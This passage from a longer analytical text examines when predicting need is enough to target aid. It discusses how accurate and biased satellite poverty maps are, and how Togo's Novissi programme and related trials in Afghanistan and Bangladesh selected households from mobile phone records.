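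Their main example is hip and knee replacement for older Americans. Patients take months to recover, so the operation is futile for someone who dies within the year. Kleinberg and colleagues predicted deaths from insurance claims and estimated that giving the operations of the riskiest tenth to other eligible patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year. Even this case required an assumption about benefit, because the riskiest patients might have been in the most pain. In a footnote, the researchers reported that visits for joint pain, physiotherapy and injections did not vary significantly with the predicted risk of death.

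Whether an agency can target a cash grant using prediction alone depends on the grant's goal. If the goal is to top up low incomes, predicting a family's pre-grant income is enough, because the grant does not change that income and adds a known amount to it. If the goal is for the family to eat properly, the agency needs to know whether the grant will change how the family eats.

### Four premises behind allocating by need

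An agency that gives aid to the households or districts with the highest predicted need relies on four premises:

1. The score identifies the people in need.
2. Those most in need gain most from the aid, or should come first anyway.
3. The aid on offer acts on the cause of the need.
4. Allocating by score does not itself change the conditions the model learned from.

Testing a model on data left out of its training can show only whether the score identifies people in need, and only if the label measures the right kind of need. The other three premises are about the effects of aid, so a model could pass the test perfectly even if all three were false.

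Whether the neediest gain most depends on how much the effect of aid varies between households. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) write the value of helping a household as W(Y(0) + effect), where W rises more slowly as people get richer. Suppose W counts equal percentage gains in income as equally good. If a grant adds 50 cents a day to every income, a family on $1 a day gains 50 per cent and a family on $2 gains 25 per cent, so the poorer family should come first. But if the poorer family gains only 10 cents a day from the grant, while the other starts a business that earns an extra dollar a day, their gains are 10 and 50 per cent, and the better-off family should come first even though W favours the poor.

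*Evaluating Treatment Benefit Predictors using Observational Data* (2024) points out that doctors make a similar assumption when they treat the patients at highest risk, namely that these patients will benefit most. This assumption failed in an American scheme that required unemployed people to attend job services if a model predicted they would spend a long time on benefits. According to Liu, Raji and colleagues, the model predicted time on benefits better than earlier models in other states, but its predictions were generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

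An agency may reply that the worst-off should come first even if others would gain more. This is a moral position, so no trial can refute it. But the aid must still help the worst-off, and the agency should accept that the total gain may be smaller.

An agency can find the right people and still send them aid that does not address the cause of their need. Liu, Barocas and colleagues (2023) analysed this problem in *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction*, using a small model that is easy to adapt to aid. In an aid version, there are 16 districts where people eat properly only if the shops have food and families have money. Each condition fails in a quarter of the districts, independently of the other, so nine districts have both, three lack only food, three lack only money and one lacks both. The agency can send each district cash or supply its traders with grain to sell, but not both.

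A perfect hunger forecast identifies all seven hungry districts. If the agency sends cash to all seven, it rescues three, and sending grain to all seven also rescues three. A survey that identifies only the districts where shops are full but families have no money predicts hunger poorly, since it misses four of the seven. But with the survey alone, the agency can rescue three districts by sending cash to only those three instead of all seven.

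The researchers proved a general version of this for outcomes that depend on a set of yes-or-no conditions. If a single action would fix the outcome for everyone, a perfect prediction of the outcome is at least as useful for choosing actions as any other measurement. If there is no such action, some other measurement is always more useful, as long as a good outcome is worth more than the action costs. They assume the planner knows how the conditions produce the outcome, so real agencies face a harder problem.

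Aid can also change the conditions that the model learned from. Suppose surveys find little hunger in a district because it receives rations every lean season. A model trained on those surveys ranks the district low, so the agency stops the rations and hunger returns. The model had estimated the district's need with rations, not without them. The opposite error occurs when a reform has lowered a risk but the training data predate it. Liu, Raji and colleagues call the resulting overestimates "zombie predictions", a term coined by critics of pretrial risk scores in American courts. Predicting separate outcomes with and without aid would avoid both errors, provided the data show who received aid and why.

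### Two hungry districts

An invented case shows how these failures combine. District A loses 30 per cent of its harvest, but its farmers have enough grain in store to live on, and its labourers keep their wages, which still buy 5 kilograms of rice a day. District B has a normal harvest, but a day's wage there now buys 2 kilograms of rice instead of 5. A labourer's family needs 3 kilograms a day, so few people go hungry in A, while every labourer's family in B is a kilogram short each day.

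The agency has a model trained on past droughts, in which each 10 per cent of lost harvest left about 8 per cent of families hungry. It predicts that 24 per cent of families will go hungry in district A and none in district B, so the agency sends its aid to A. The model may have predicted hunger very well in droughts that were not in its training data. In all of those droughts, labourers also lost their jobs and the grain stores emptied when the harvest failed, so harvest loss alone predicted hunger well. This year the harvest failed in A, while in B wages lost their value.

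If the model had data on wages and food prices, and were trained on some past seasons like B's, it could rank B first, but the agency would still have to decide what to send. Suppose B has 1,000 labourers' families. Each earns 100 rupees a day and spends all of it on rice, which has risen from 20 to 50 rupees a kilogram. The agency considers a grant of 50 rupees a day, the price of the missing kilogram.

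Perhaps city buyers have bid up the price, but the roads are open and traders will bring in as much rice as people will buy at 50 rupees. Or perhaps an armed group has cut off the rice that B normally buys from elsewhere, leaving these families 2,000 kilograms a day no matter what they pay. In both cases, each family eats 2 kilograms before any aid arrives, so an accurate hunger forecast would be the same.

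| Situation in B | Price per kg | Family with cash | Family without cash | Total for 1,000 families |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No cash aid | 50 rupees | – | 2 kg | 2,000 kg |
| Roads open, cash to half | 50 rupees | 3 kg | 2 kg | 2,500 kg |
| Roads open, cash to all | 50 rupees | 3 kg | – | 3,000 kg |
| Sealed off, cash to half | 62.5 rupees | 2.4 kg | 1.6 kg | 2,000 kg |
| Sealed off, cash to all | 75 rupees | 2 kg | – | 2,000 kg |

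When the roads are open, cash closes the gap for every family that receives it. In the sealed district, giving cash to every family raises the price of food by half without getting anyone more to eat. If only half the families receive cash, they outbid the other half, who were already short of food and now get even less. In a real siege, higher prices might attract smugglers or persuade richer households to sell some of their stores, but much of the money would still just push prices up.

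The table also shows how a careful study could mislead the agency. If researchers compared families with and without cash, they would find that recipients ate 1 kilogram more in the open district and 0.8 kilograms more in the sealed one. Cash would seem to work almost equally well in both. Such comparisons assume no interference, meaning that one family's outcome does not depend on what other families receive. This assumption fails in the sealed district, so if the agency trusted the result and extended the grant to everyone, the gain would disappear.

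### When a prediction is enough

The best defence of prediction alone is that agencies often know the remedy already. In Yamin's set-up, the clearest case, a transfer of $10 adds $10 to a family's income by arithmetic, so if the goal is to raise incomes towards a poverty line, the only unknown is how far below it each family falls. An agency with perfect information but too little money to end poverty would do best to raise the poorest families to one common income and give nothing to the rest. Any improvement in predicting income would bring the agency closer to that plan.

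The remedy need not work equally well for everyone, as long as it works well enough. In Los Angeles, two university research centres have used records from several public services to predict who will become homeless, so that outreach workers can offer those people a sizeable sum to spend on their most pressing needs. Liu, Raji and colleagues judge that a prediction suffices here if the money is so effective that differences between people hardly matter. In a famine, free rations come closer than cash to working for everyone. They would feed a labourer's family in either version of District B if the lorries could get through, and the agency would not need to know why the family was hungry.

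Estimates of who benefits can also be unreliable. In *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, Sharma and Wilder (2024) used data from five randomised trials and found that targeting by estimated benefit clearly beat targeting by predicted need in only one. The other trials had too few people, or too little information about them, for a model to learn reliably who gained most, and most agencies have no randomised trial to learn from.

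Cerdà-Bautista and colleagues had to use ordinary records to estimate the effect of cash aid on malnutrition across 57 Somali districts from 2016 to 2022. Lacking better data, they measured cash aid by the number of people receiving credit or remittances. They found no statistically significant effect nationally. In Baidoa, a district with better data, most of their estimates were significant. But six of the nine significant results they list for Baidoa failed a placebo test, in which randomly shuffling the cash figures should have made the effect disappear. Their causal graph also has market prices influencing who receives cash, so it cannot include cash raising prices in the same period, as it does in the sealed district.

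An agency may therefore do better by predicting need accurately and using a well-understood remedy than by estimating each family's benefit poorly. But knowing that a remedy works is causal knowledge, and it may not carry over to a new place or goal. Kleinberg and colleagues describe finding the young people at highest risk, so that programmes can target them, as a prediction problem, but that is right only if the programmes are known to help those young people.

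For cash aid, the missing knowledge is often about the district rather than the household. In District B, the agency could ask the rice traders whether they could restock at the current price, and would not need to estimate a treatment effect for each of the 1,000 families.

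## What satellite poverty maps measure and miss

A satellite poverty map uses a model to estimate how well off each place is from satellite images. Whether the places with the lowest estimates are the neediest depends on how accurate the map is and what kind of hardship its makers trained the model to predict.

Satellite poverty maps appeal to agencies because household surveys are rare. Yeh, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Using publicly available satellite imagery and deep learning to understand economic well-being*, found that at least four years pass between national surveys of consumption or assets in most African countries. They calculated that a given African household will appear in such a survey less than once every 1,000 years. Satellites take a cloud-free picture of that household's location at least weekly, on average.

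### From a survey to a map

Map-makers start with a household survey that records locations. Most poverty maps of Africa rely on the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), which visit 20 to 30 households in each cluster, roughly a village or an urban neighbourhood. To protect privacy, the organisers randomly shift each cluster's published coordinates by up to 2 kilometres in towns and usually up to 5 kilometres in the countryside.

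The answers then become a label, usually an asset index, which is a weighted sum of possessions and housing traits such as a radio, a bicycle or a finished floor. The weights are chosen so that the index captures as much of the variation between households as a single number can. The map-makers average the index over each cluster. Some use consumption instead, but few African surveys publish consumption data with locations.

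Yeh and colleagues then used satellite images of a square 6.72 kilometres wide around each cluster's published position, assuming that the true position fell inside it. The night-time images show lights, and the daytime images come from the American Landsat satellites, with each pixel 30 metres across. A neural network reduces each image to a list of numbers, called features, that reflect patterns such as dense building, farmland, water and desert. The map-makers fit a regression that predicts surveyed wealth from these features, then apply it to images of places that have not been surveyed.

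Map-makers test the result on surveyed clusters left out of the training. The usual score is

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where yᵢ is the measured wealth of place i, ŷᵢ is its predicted wealth and ȳ is the average over all places. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no improvement on giving every place the average. Some papers report r², the squared correlation, which shows how closely predictions line up with measurements but ignores a constant error. A map that rated every village 10 points too rich could still have an r² of 1.

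### From night lights to general-purpose models

Economists first used night lights as a direct measure of economic activity. Lights are poor at distinguishing between very poor villages, because those with little electricity are all nearly dark. In *Combining satellite imagery and machine learning to predict poverty*, Jean, Burke and colleagues (2016) instead used night lights to help train a model. A survey covers only hundreds of places in a country, too few to train a large neural network from scratch. The researchers therefore took a network that had learned to sort ordinary photographs into 1,000 categories and trained it further to predict night-time brightness from daytime satellite images. The network learned to detect features such as roads and urban areas, which the researchers then used in a regression on the survey data. In five African countries, their models explained 55 to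 75 per cent of the variation in asset wealth between survey clusters.

Yeh and colleagues trained a network to predict wealth directly, using 19,669 villages in 23 African countries. Its predictions explained about 70 per cent of the variation in village wealth in countries left out of training. The figure rose to 83 per cent when they averaged the villages in each district, because errors in individual villages partly cancel out.

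*Micro-estimates of wealth for all low- and middle-income countries* (Chi, Fang and colleagues, 2022) describes Meta's Relative Wealth Index, which combines satellite images with data on connectivity. The index covers nearly 100 low- and middle-income countries in cells about 2.4 kilometres wide, and estimates the wealth of each cell only relative to others in the same country. Togo used estimates of this kind to direct emergency cash during the pandemic.

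The newest maps start from general-purpose models trained on huge numbers of satellite images without survey labels. *Leveraging Compact Satellite Embeddings and Graph Neural Networks for Large-Scale Poverty Mapping* (Pettersson and Daoud, 2025) uses AlphaEarth, Google DeepMind's ready-made image features, to predict wealth as recorded in 37 DHS datasets. Linking each place to its neighbours improved accuracy slightly. *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring* (Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues, 2026) introduces Tempov, a model trained on three million pairs of Landsat images and then adapted to survey and census data. With full census data, Tempov explained 85 to 87 per cent of the variation in wealth between small areas in Malawi and 73 to 74 per cent in Mozambique. A single model for all of Africa, trained on the sparser DHS data, had an R² of 0.63.

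Reported accuracy has risen less than this history might suggest. *Beyond Point Predictions* (Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues, 2026) lists eight recent papers with R² values from 0.56 to 0.76. That is close to the range Jean and colleagues reported for assets a decade earlier, though the data and tests differ. The clearer advance is that models need fewer labels. In Malawi, Tempov used only 144 surveyed places to match rival general-purpose models that used ten times as many.

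### Good scores and wide errors

A model with an R² of 0.75 still has a typical error of half the standard deviation of wealth across places (√(1 − 0.75) = 0.5). Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues had a model with this R², and used data on about 70,000 neighbourhoods in 38 African countries, with wealth measured on an asset index from 0 to 100. For each neighbourhood they calculated a range that should contain the true value 90 per cent of the time, and the median range was 28.7 points wide. For an average neighbourhood, that means a range from 18 to 47, or from homes with basic floors and few durable goods to homes with televisions and refrigerators.

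They then set a poverty line at 20 points and classified neighbourhoods by the model's best estimates, without allowing for uncertainty. This misclassified 20 per cent of the neighbourhoods that were really below the line and 13 per cent of those above it. An agency using these estimates and that line would have an exclusion error of 20 per cent, even before accounting for differences between households within a neighbourhood.

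Predictions also make the poorest places look richer than they are and the richest look poorer. This happens because models are trained to keep squared errors small, so when an image could show either a very poor place or a moderately poor one, the model guesses closer to the average. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud, 2025) reports that, across about 69,000 African clusters, a true difference of 1 point between places appeared as 0.79 points in the predictions. If the average index is 30, a place at 10 would on average be predicted at about 14, and a place at 70 at about 62.

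Shrinking every estimate toward the average by the same proportion does not change their order, so a programme that takes the poorest fifth of places would still select the same ones. It does affect a programme with a fixed poverty line, because some places below the line will appear to be above it. The ranking becomes less accurate when the errors differ between kinds of place, as they do between urban and rural areas.

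### Town, country and village

Much of a satellite poverty map's accuracy comes from detecting that towns are richer than the countryside. In *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023) tested maps of ten countries, including Nigeria, India, Peru and the United States. The rank correlation between predicted and measured wealth was 0.71 to 0.83 across whole countries, but 0.51 to 0.74 among urban areas alone and 0.40 to 0.82 among rural areas alone. In eight of the ten countries, knowing only whether a place was urban gave a correlation with wealth of 0.51 to 0.77.

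Yeh and colleagues found that their model could still distinguish richer from poorer places within urban or rural areas. But most of its power came from separating wealthier places from poorer ones, and it was less able to tell the poor from the nearly poor. Figures from Jean and colleagues similarly imply that their model explained only about 22 per cent of the variation in consumption among clusters that consumed less than twice the international poverty line per head. Some drop is inevitable because a narrower group has less variation to explain, but aid programmes often have to choose within such a group.

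Aiken and colleagues simulated programmes that gave aid to the poorest fifth of places in each country. The maps identified 54 to 71 per cent of these places, so exclusion and inclusion error were both between 29 and 46 per cent. The maps found 38 to 73 per cent of the poorest fifth when a programme covered only rural areas, and 46 to 65 per cent when it covered only urban areas. Many real programmes cover only rural or only urban areas, so a map's national score can be a misleading guide to its accuracy for them.

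National programmes also divided aid wrongly between urban and rural areas. In eight countries, rural areas received 1 to 5 percentage points less than they would have if aid had been based on surveyed wealth. The researchers attribute this mainly to predictions being pulled towards the average, which makes poor rural places look better off. In the Philippines and the United States, where wealth depends less on whether a place is urban, rural areas received 2 to 3 points too much. The models there seem to have linked built-up land with wealth and missed poor city neighbourhoods.

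One remedy is to shift the urban and rural predictions so that each group has the right average. This helped in several countries but could make errors worse in the Philippines and the United States, where it moved still more aid to rural areas. Another remedy is to set a separate cut-off for each group, which brought the split of aid between urban and rural areas close to the correct one in all ten countries. Both remedies require knowing which places are urban. When Aiken and colleagues used satellite predictions of urban status instead, the errors mostly remained.

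A map of average wealth cannot show which households in a village are poor. Suppose an agency has a perfectly accurate map of average wealth in ten villages of 100 households each. In three villages 60 households are poor, and in the other seven 20 are. If the agency gives aid to everyone in the three poorest villages, it reaches 180 poor households and misses 140, an exclusion error of 44 per cent, and 40 per cent of the households it aids are not poor. Better images would not reduce these errors. The agency would also need to choose among households.

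### Change over time

Tracking changes in wealth is harder than comparing places, because wealth usually changes little in a few years and surveys contain noise at both dates. Yeh and colleagues' satellite models explained only 15 to 17 per cent of the variation in changes in village wealth, and models that used night lights alone explained less than 1 per cent. The main models explained 35 per cent when the researchers measured change with an index built directly from the assets households had gained or lost, and about 50 per cent when they averaged that index over districts.

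Satellite models also predict levels better than changes where data are plentiful. Khachiyan, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Using Neural Networks to Predict Microspatial Economic Growth*, predicted income and population for small squares of the United States. Their R² was 0.85 to 0.91 for levels but 0.32 to 0.46 for changes over a decade.

Zheng and colleagues' model, Tempov, explained 69 per cent of the variation in ten-year changes in wealth in Malawi and 46 per cent in Mozambique, while many rival models did little better than chance. Those results required training on full censuses from both dates, which already show much of what has changed. When the researchers used the recent census with only 5 per cent of the earlier one, the figures fell to 31 per cent in Malawi and 29 per cent in Mozambique.

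Labels also go out of date. Zheng and colleagues compared an earlier census with one taken ten years later. The R² was 0.42 in Malawi and −0.71 in Mozambique, where the old figures were less accurate than giving every place the new average. R² exaggerates the problem for targeting, because a general rise in wealth would lower it without changing which places are poorest. Aiken and colleagues found no clear link between a map's accuracy and the years between survey and images. However, they checked the predictions against the same old surveys, so they could not measure how far the maps had drifted from current conditions.

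### Assets and consumption

Official poverty rates usually depend on household consumption or income, which satellite models predict less well than they predict assets. Jean and colleagues' models explained 37 to 55 per cent of the variation in consumption, compared with 55 to 75 per cent for assets. To find out why, they built an asset index from a Ugandan survey that also recorded consumption. They concluded that the gap probably came from the difference between consumption and assets, not from differences between surveys. Assets may be easier to predict because they reflect a household's long-run position, as do slow-changing landscape features.

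Meta's index also tracks assets more closely than predicted poverty. According to the World Bank's *How partial registries and data fusion can improve targeting*, its correlation with an asset index from a small census in rural Kenya was about 0.84, but its correlation with a measure of predicted poverty from the same data was only about 0.40. One reason is family size, because eight people can share a roof as easily as four but need twice as much food.

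The same article describes a test in ten districts of Malawi, where researchers ranked villages by average consumption. Meta's index had a rank correlation of 0.14 with the census benchmark, close to no relationship. Survey data combined with public geospatial data (map data on features of each place) reached 0.19. The best method, which added a simulated registry of proxy means test traits for every household in a sample of villages, reached 0.61. This comparison favours the registry because the researchers drew both it and the benchmark from the same census. The result still suggests that an agency choosing among those villages would learn more from a brief visit to some of them than from a ready-made wealth map.

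The usual validation is also flawed, because survey estimates for small areas are noisy. In *Poverty mapping in the age of machine learning*, Corral, Henderson and Segovia (2025) avoided this problem by treating a very large 2015 Mexican survey as a full census, so they knew each municipality's true poverty rate. They drew 500 samples from it and used each to build maps by several methods. They report in the World Bank's *Can machine learning help us create a better poverty map?* that machine learning rivalled the Bank's traditional methods when it had good census data about each municipality, but did not produce suitable estimates from public geospatial data alone.

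Noise in surveys can also make an accurate map look inaccurate. Yeh and colleagues compared surveys and satellite predictions with census data from eight countries, and the surveys matched the census only slightly better than the predictions did. But they were measuring assets, whereas the Mexican test concerned poverty rates. The Mexican test also used summary data for each municipality rather than features learned from images, so a model like Tempov might still do better. Zheng and colleagues have not tested Tempov on consumption because hardly any public datasets include both consumption and location.

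Satellite data can still improve a survey that measures the right thing. The World Bank's *How data integration can improve socioeconomic measurement* compares several estimates with the official poverty rate in Mexican municipalities. The correlation was 0.6 for an asset index and 0.8 for an income survey alone. Adding geospatial data to the survey raised its correlation to 0.86, about the same improvement as making the survey 2.4 times larger. Estimates from a five-year-old census had a higher correlation, 0.9.

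### Using a map to judge a programme

Researchers also use maps to estimate a programme's effect, by comparing predicted wealth in places with and without it. Shrinkage then makes programmes look less effective. If predictions equal k times true wealth plus a constant and random noise, an effect of τ will appear as k × τ. With k at 0.79, a true gain of 10 points looks like 7.9. *Using Satellite Imagery and Machine Learning to Estimate the Livelihood Impact* (2021), Ratledge and colleagues' study of electricity access, raised this problem for studies that compare changes over time in places with and without a programme.

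The simplest correction is to estimate k and the constant m on surveyed places left out of training, then replace each prediction Ŷ with (Ŷ − m)/k. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud compared this with other methods in a simulation where they knew the true effects. A slope of 1 in the table means estimated effects are neither shrunk nor exaggerated.

| Method | How it works | Slope | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
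| No correction | Uses the map as it is | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Ratledge's penalty | Retrains the model with a penalty for bias in the worst-predicted fifth of places | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Prediction-powered inference | Subtracts the average error found in new survey data | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Linear calibration | Reverses the shrinkage using k and m | 1.01 | 0.05 |
| Tweedie's correction | Adjusts each prediction according to how common similar predictions are | 1.00 | 0.04 |

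On real African data, Ratledge's penalty nearly removed the shrinkage, with a slope of 0.99, but lowered R² from about 0.75 to between 0.67 and 0.70. Prediction-powered inference improves with more new survey data, which is expensive to collect. Linear calibration and Tweedie's correction need no new data, so one team can correct a map once and others can use it to study many programmes.

These last two corrections assume that a programme does not affect the model's errors, which is a causal assumption. If a programme builds a power line, the village becomes brighter at night, and a map that uses night lights would show a gain in wealth even if no one there became richer. If families spend a cash grant on food, the map could understate the benefit because it would hardly show in an image, and dividing by k corrects neither error.

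### Roofs, roads and wages

In a price crisis, most of what a satellite image shows stays the same. By May 1943 a day's wage near Bolpur bought only about a third as much rice as in February, but the huts, roads and fields were still there. A sale of assets may also be invisible from above. Many hungry smallholders in Bengal sold their fields and may have lost the main thing they owned, but a field looks the same after it is sold.

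Satellite images can show some causes of entitlement failure, such as a storm that wrecks a fishing fleet or a failed harvest, and hunger forecasts use satellite data on crops and pasture. But images do not show the price of rice, an employer who stops hiring, a lender who refuses credit or a government that ends a ration.

Developers build wealth maps in ways that make the maps even less sensitive to sudden hardship. Zheng and colleagues trained Tempov on pairs of images of the same place in different seasons to teach it to ignore seasonal change. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud combined three years of images into one. Both choices make sense for measuring lasting wealth, which doesn't change with the seasonal color of a village's fields. But they also mean that the map should look much the same in the hungry months before harvest as after it. Meta's index shows only how places compare with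 each other, so it would not reveal a crisis that hit a whole country equally.

Satellite poverty maps were meant to measure chronic poverty. Assets are a reasonable guide to where people have been poor for years, which a government needs to know when deciding where to build clinics or start a permanent grant. People with few assets also have less to sell when a crisis comes. But people with similar assets can face very different risks, as the sharecropper and the hired labourer did in Bengal.

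Another reply is that many places have no better data, so maps should be compared with guesswork or an old census. This argument is strong where no recent census exists, although maps tend to be less accurate in countries without local surveys. The review *Poverty Mapping* (2026) lists one set of models whose R² was 0.72 to 0.78 in Malawi, Tanzania and Uganda but fell to 0.40 to 0.54 in countries outside the training data. Tempov kept an r² above 0.65 in new countries, so it still ranked places fairly well, but its estimates of their wealth became less reliable.

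Agencies can also use a map to decide where to survey. Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues designed a method in which the agency gives aid without a survey where the model predicts with high confidence that a neighbourhood is poor, withholds it where the model predicts with high confidence that it is not, and surveys the rest. The agency sets a limit on the share of eligible neighbourhoods it misses. In simulations for 17 countries, this method delivered more aid per eligible neighbourhood, on average, than surveying everyone or giving to everyone. The limit holds only on average across the population, and only if the agency has a recent local survey to measure the model's errors. Such surveys are becoming scarcer. The United States paid for the DHS through its aid agency, and after cuts to that agency, Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud thought new rounds were unlikely.

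## How accurately algorithms choose households

Aid programs can use satellite maps to direct aid to poor villages, but they still have to choose among the people who live there. In 2020, Togo's government had money for some of its rural poor but no list of who they were, so it chose recipients partly by how they used their phones.

### Emergency cash in Togo

Togo's Novissi program began on 8 April 2020, after lockdowns had stopped many Togolese from working. The last census dated from 2011 and did not record wealth, so the government used its voter roll, which listed each person's home area and occupation. Informal workers in and around the capital, Lomé, could dial a code on any basic phone, enter their voter number and receive mobile money. Women received about $22.50 a month and men about $20, for three months. This phase paid roughly 510,000 people.

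The next phase, with GiveDirectly, was for the rural poor. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues helped the government choose recipients in two steps, described in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022). They first averaged satellite estimates of wealth over each of Togo's 397 cantons, the country's smallest administrative units, and the government limited the programme to the 100 poorest. These estimates had a correlation of 0.57 with average consumption in a national survey.

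The second step was to rank people within those cantons. In September 2020, interviewers surveyed 8,915 mobile subscribers who seemed, from their calls, to live there. A full consumption survey takes about three hours in person, so they instead asked about assets and family in a 40-minute phone call. The researchers turned the answers into a proxy means test score, trained a model to predict that score from seven months of phone records, and applied the model to every subscriber in the country. People who registered from the 100 cantons qualified if the model estimated their consumption at below $1.25 a day. The budget of about $4 million covered 29 per cent of registrants. J-PAL reports that this phase eventually enrolled more than 138,500 people.

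The phone model was therefore predicting the proxy means test score, which is itself a prediction of consumption. The proxy means test explained 48 per cent of the variation in consumption across Togo, but a version fitted only to rural households explained 17 per cent. The phone model's estimates had a correlation of 0.41 with the proxy means test, so they captured about 17 per cent of its variation. Much of this came from geography. Statistics on where people made their calls gave a correlation of 0.35 on their own, partly because the proxy means test included the person's prefecture, the unit above the canton.

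The label also determined what kind of hardship the programme could find. Whether a family owns a toilet, radio or motorcycle changes little during a lockdown, so the score, like a wealth map, could not identify a market trader who had just lost her customers. This suited the rural phase, in which the government aimed to reach the poorest. But Cina Lawson, the minister in charge, had said Novissi was also meant for those "most impacted by the anti-COVID measures". Aiken and colleagues suggest that a model could instead learn to identify people whose consumption has fallen most. That would require surveys from before and after the shock.

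### How many of the poorest it missed

The researchers tested the method by simulating programmes with places for 29 per cent of people and counting how many of the poorest 29 per cent each would miss. For the rural programme, they used the phone survey and took the proxy means test as the measure of poverty. For a nationwide programme, they used 4,171 households from an in-person survey of 2018–19, which had measured consumption. Each figure below is both the exclusion and the inclusion error.

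| Method | Error in the 100 poorest cantons | Error nationwide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phone records with machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Informal workers (Novissi's first rule) | 78% | 76% |
| Farm workers | 59% | 48% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Asset index | 70% | 46% |
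| Ten-question poverty scorecard | – | 40% |
| Proxy means test | – | 37% |
| Lottery | 70% | 71% |

Aiken and colleagues summarise these results in relative terms. The phone method's exclusion errors were 4 to 21 per cent lower than those of the geographic options, and 9 to 35 per cent higher than those of methods that need a full registry of households. The 21 per cent is the difference between errors of 67 and 53 per cent in the rural programme, and the 4 per cent is the difference between 52 and 50 per cent nationwide. The comparison with registry methods comes only from the nationwide simulation, where the phone method's error was 50 per cent, against 46 for an asset index and 37 for a proxy means test. Togo had no full household registry in 2020. The researchers also fitted and tested the proxy means test on the same survey, which gave it an advantage that a real one would lack.

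Choosing farm workers would have found the poorest people almost as well as the algorithm did in the rural programme, and slightly better nationwide. The government could have done this with the voter roll and the 2018–19 survey, which showed that farm workers were the poorest occupational group. Novissi's original rule did worse than a lottery at finding the poorest, though its purpose was to help people who had lost work because of the lockdown.

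The rural figure of 53 per cent needs some caution because it measures disagreement with a proxy means test that is itself a rough guide to consumption in the countryside. When the researchers limited the nationwide simulation to rural households and used measured consumption as the benchmark, every method did worse. However, the phone method's lead over choosing whole cantons grew, so its advantage in rural areas does not depend on using the proxy means test as the benchmark.

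### People without a score

The error rates in the table count only people with an active phone. In 2018–19, about 15 per cent of Togolese households, and 23 per cent of rural ones, had no phone. Individual ownership was lower still, at 71 per cent of men and 33 per cent of women in rural areas. Novissi let several people register through one handset if each had a separate SIM card and voter number, but borrowing a handset does not give a person a calling history.

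Some people with phones could not be scored either. The model could score only SIM cards that had been used to call or text between March and September 2020, and 27 per cent of the cards people registered with had not been. Some people had probably bought new cards to apply, while others used the spare card in a phone that holds two.

Aiken and colleagues estimate that only 35 to 46 per cent of eligible voters in the 100 cantons tried to register, and that 72 per cent of those succeeded, after an average of four attempts. Among the poorest people who registered, the algorithm correctly selected 61 per cent, compared with 47 per cent among all the poorest subscribers. If 35 to 40 per cent of the poorest voters tried to register, 72 per cent of those succeeded and the algorithm selected 61 per cent of those who registered, then the programme reached only roughly 15 to 18 per cent of the poorest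 voters. That is an exclusion error above 80 per cent, even before subtracting people whose SIM cards had no history. A perfect algorithm would have raised the share reached to only 25 to 29 per cent, so radio announcements and a simpler registration menu might have helped more people than better predictions.

According to J-PAL's *Using Mobile Phone and Satellite Data to Target Togo's Emergency Cash Transfer*, the algorithm did not unfairly exclude women or any ethnic, religious or age group. The tests used the 4,171 households from the 2018–19 survey whose phone numbers matched active phone records. They left out the other 2,000 households, including those without phones, who were poorer on average. Households that gave no phone number consumed $1.75 per person a day, compared with $2.56 for those that gave one. The tests also compared households only by traits of the household head, such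 as sex, ethnicity, religion, age and disability. Novissi paid individuals, but the tests could not measure how the algorithm treated a married woman whose husband was the household head.

One of the tests could also miss large errors. It subtracted the share of a group that was truly among the poorest from the share that the method selected, which is

(FP − FN)/N

where FP is the number of people in the group whom the method wrongly selected, FN the number it wrongly excluded and N the size of the group. The result is zero whenever the two kinds of mistake are equally common. Suppose 30 of 100 households headed by women are poor, and a method selects 30 of the 100 but only 10 of the poor ones. The group has received the right number of places and passes the test, yet two thirds of its poor households get nothing. A second test compared how far each group's predicted ranks lay above or below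 their true ranks. It found small differences in accuracy between groups, but none that the phone method consistently ranked as too rich. The geographic methods produced the largest gaps between groups.

### Afghanistan and Bangladesh

Researchers also tested phone-based selection in Afghanistan before the Togo programme and in Bangladesh after it. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2022) developed the methods on which Togo's were based and tested them on an Afghan programme that gave ultra-poor families livestock or other productive assets, along with cash and training. Villagers first ranked their neighbours by wealth. Officials and a local charity then checked the poorest families against six criteria, such as having no adult male earner or children who worked for pay, and a family qualified if it met at least three. The researchers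 matched 535 surveyed households to one phone company's records and trained a model to predict which of them the programme had classed as ultra-poor.

Aiken and colleagues compared phone records with a proxy means test and with meetings of neighbours for the 5,006 households surveyed in Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh. The table gives the share of the target group that each method missed in the two countries.

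| Method | Afghanistan (ultra-poor families) | Bangladesh (lowest consumption) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phone records | 58% | 68% |
| Asset index | 51% | 60% |
| Measured consumption | 55% | – |
| Proxy means test | – | 48% |
| Community meeting | – | 74% |
| Neighbours' private ratings | – | 69% |
| Phone records, assets and consumption combined | 45% | – |
| Lottery | 73% | 79% |

These errors are hard to compare across countries because the programmes had different numbers of places, so a lottery serves as a common standard. In all three countries, selection using phone records picked out 1.5 to 1.7 times as many of the target group as a lottery. The proxy means test picked out 2.2 times as many as a lottery in Togo and 2.5 times as many in Bangladesh. Phone records therefore contain information about poverty, but less than a good survey.

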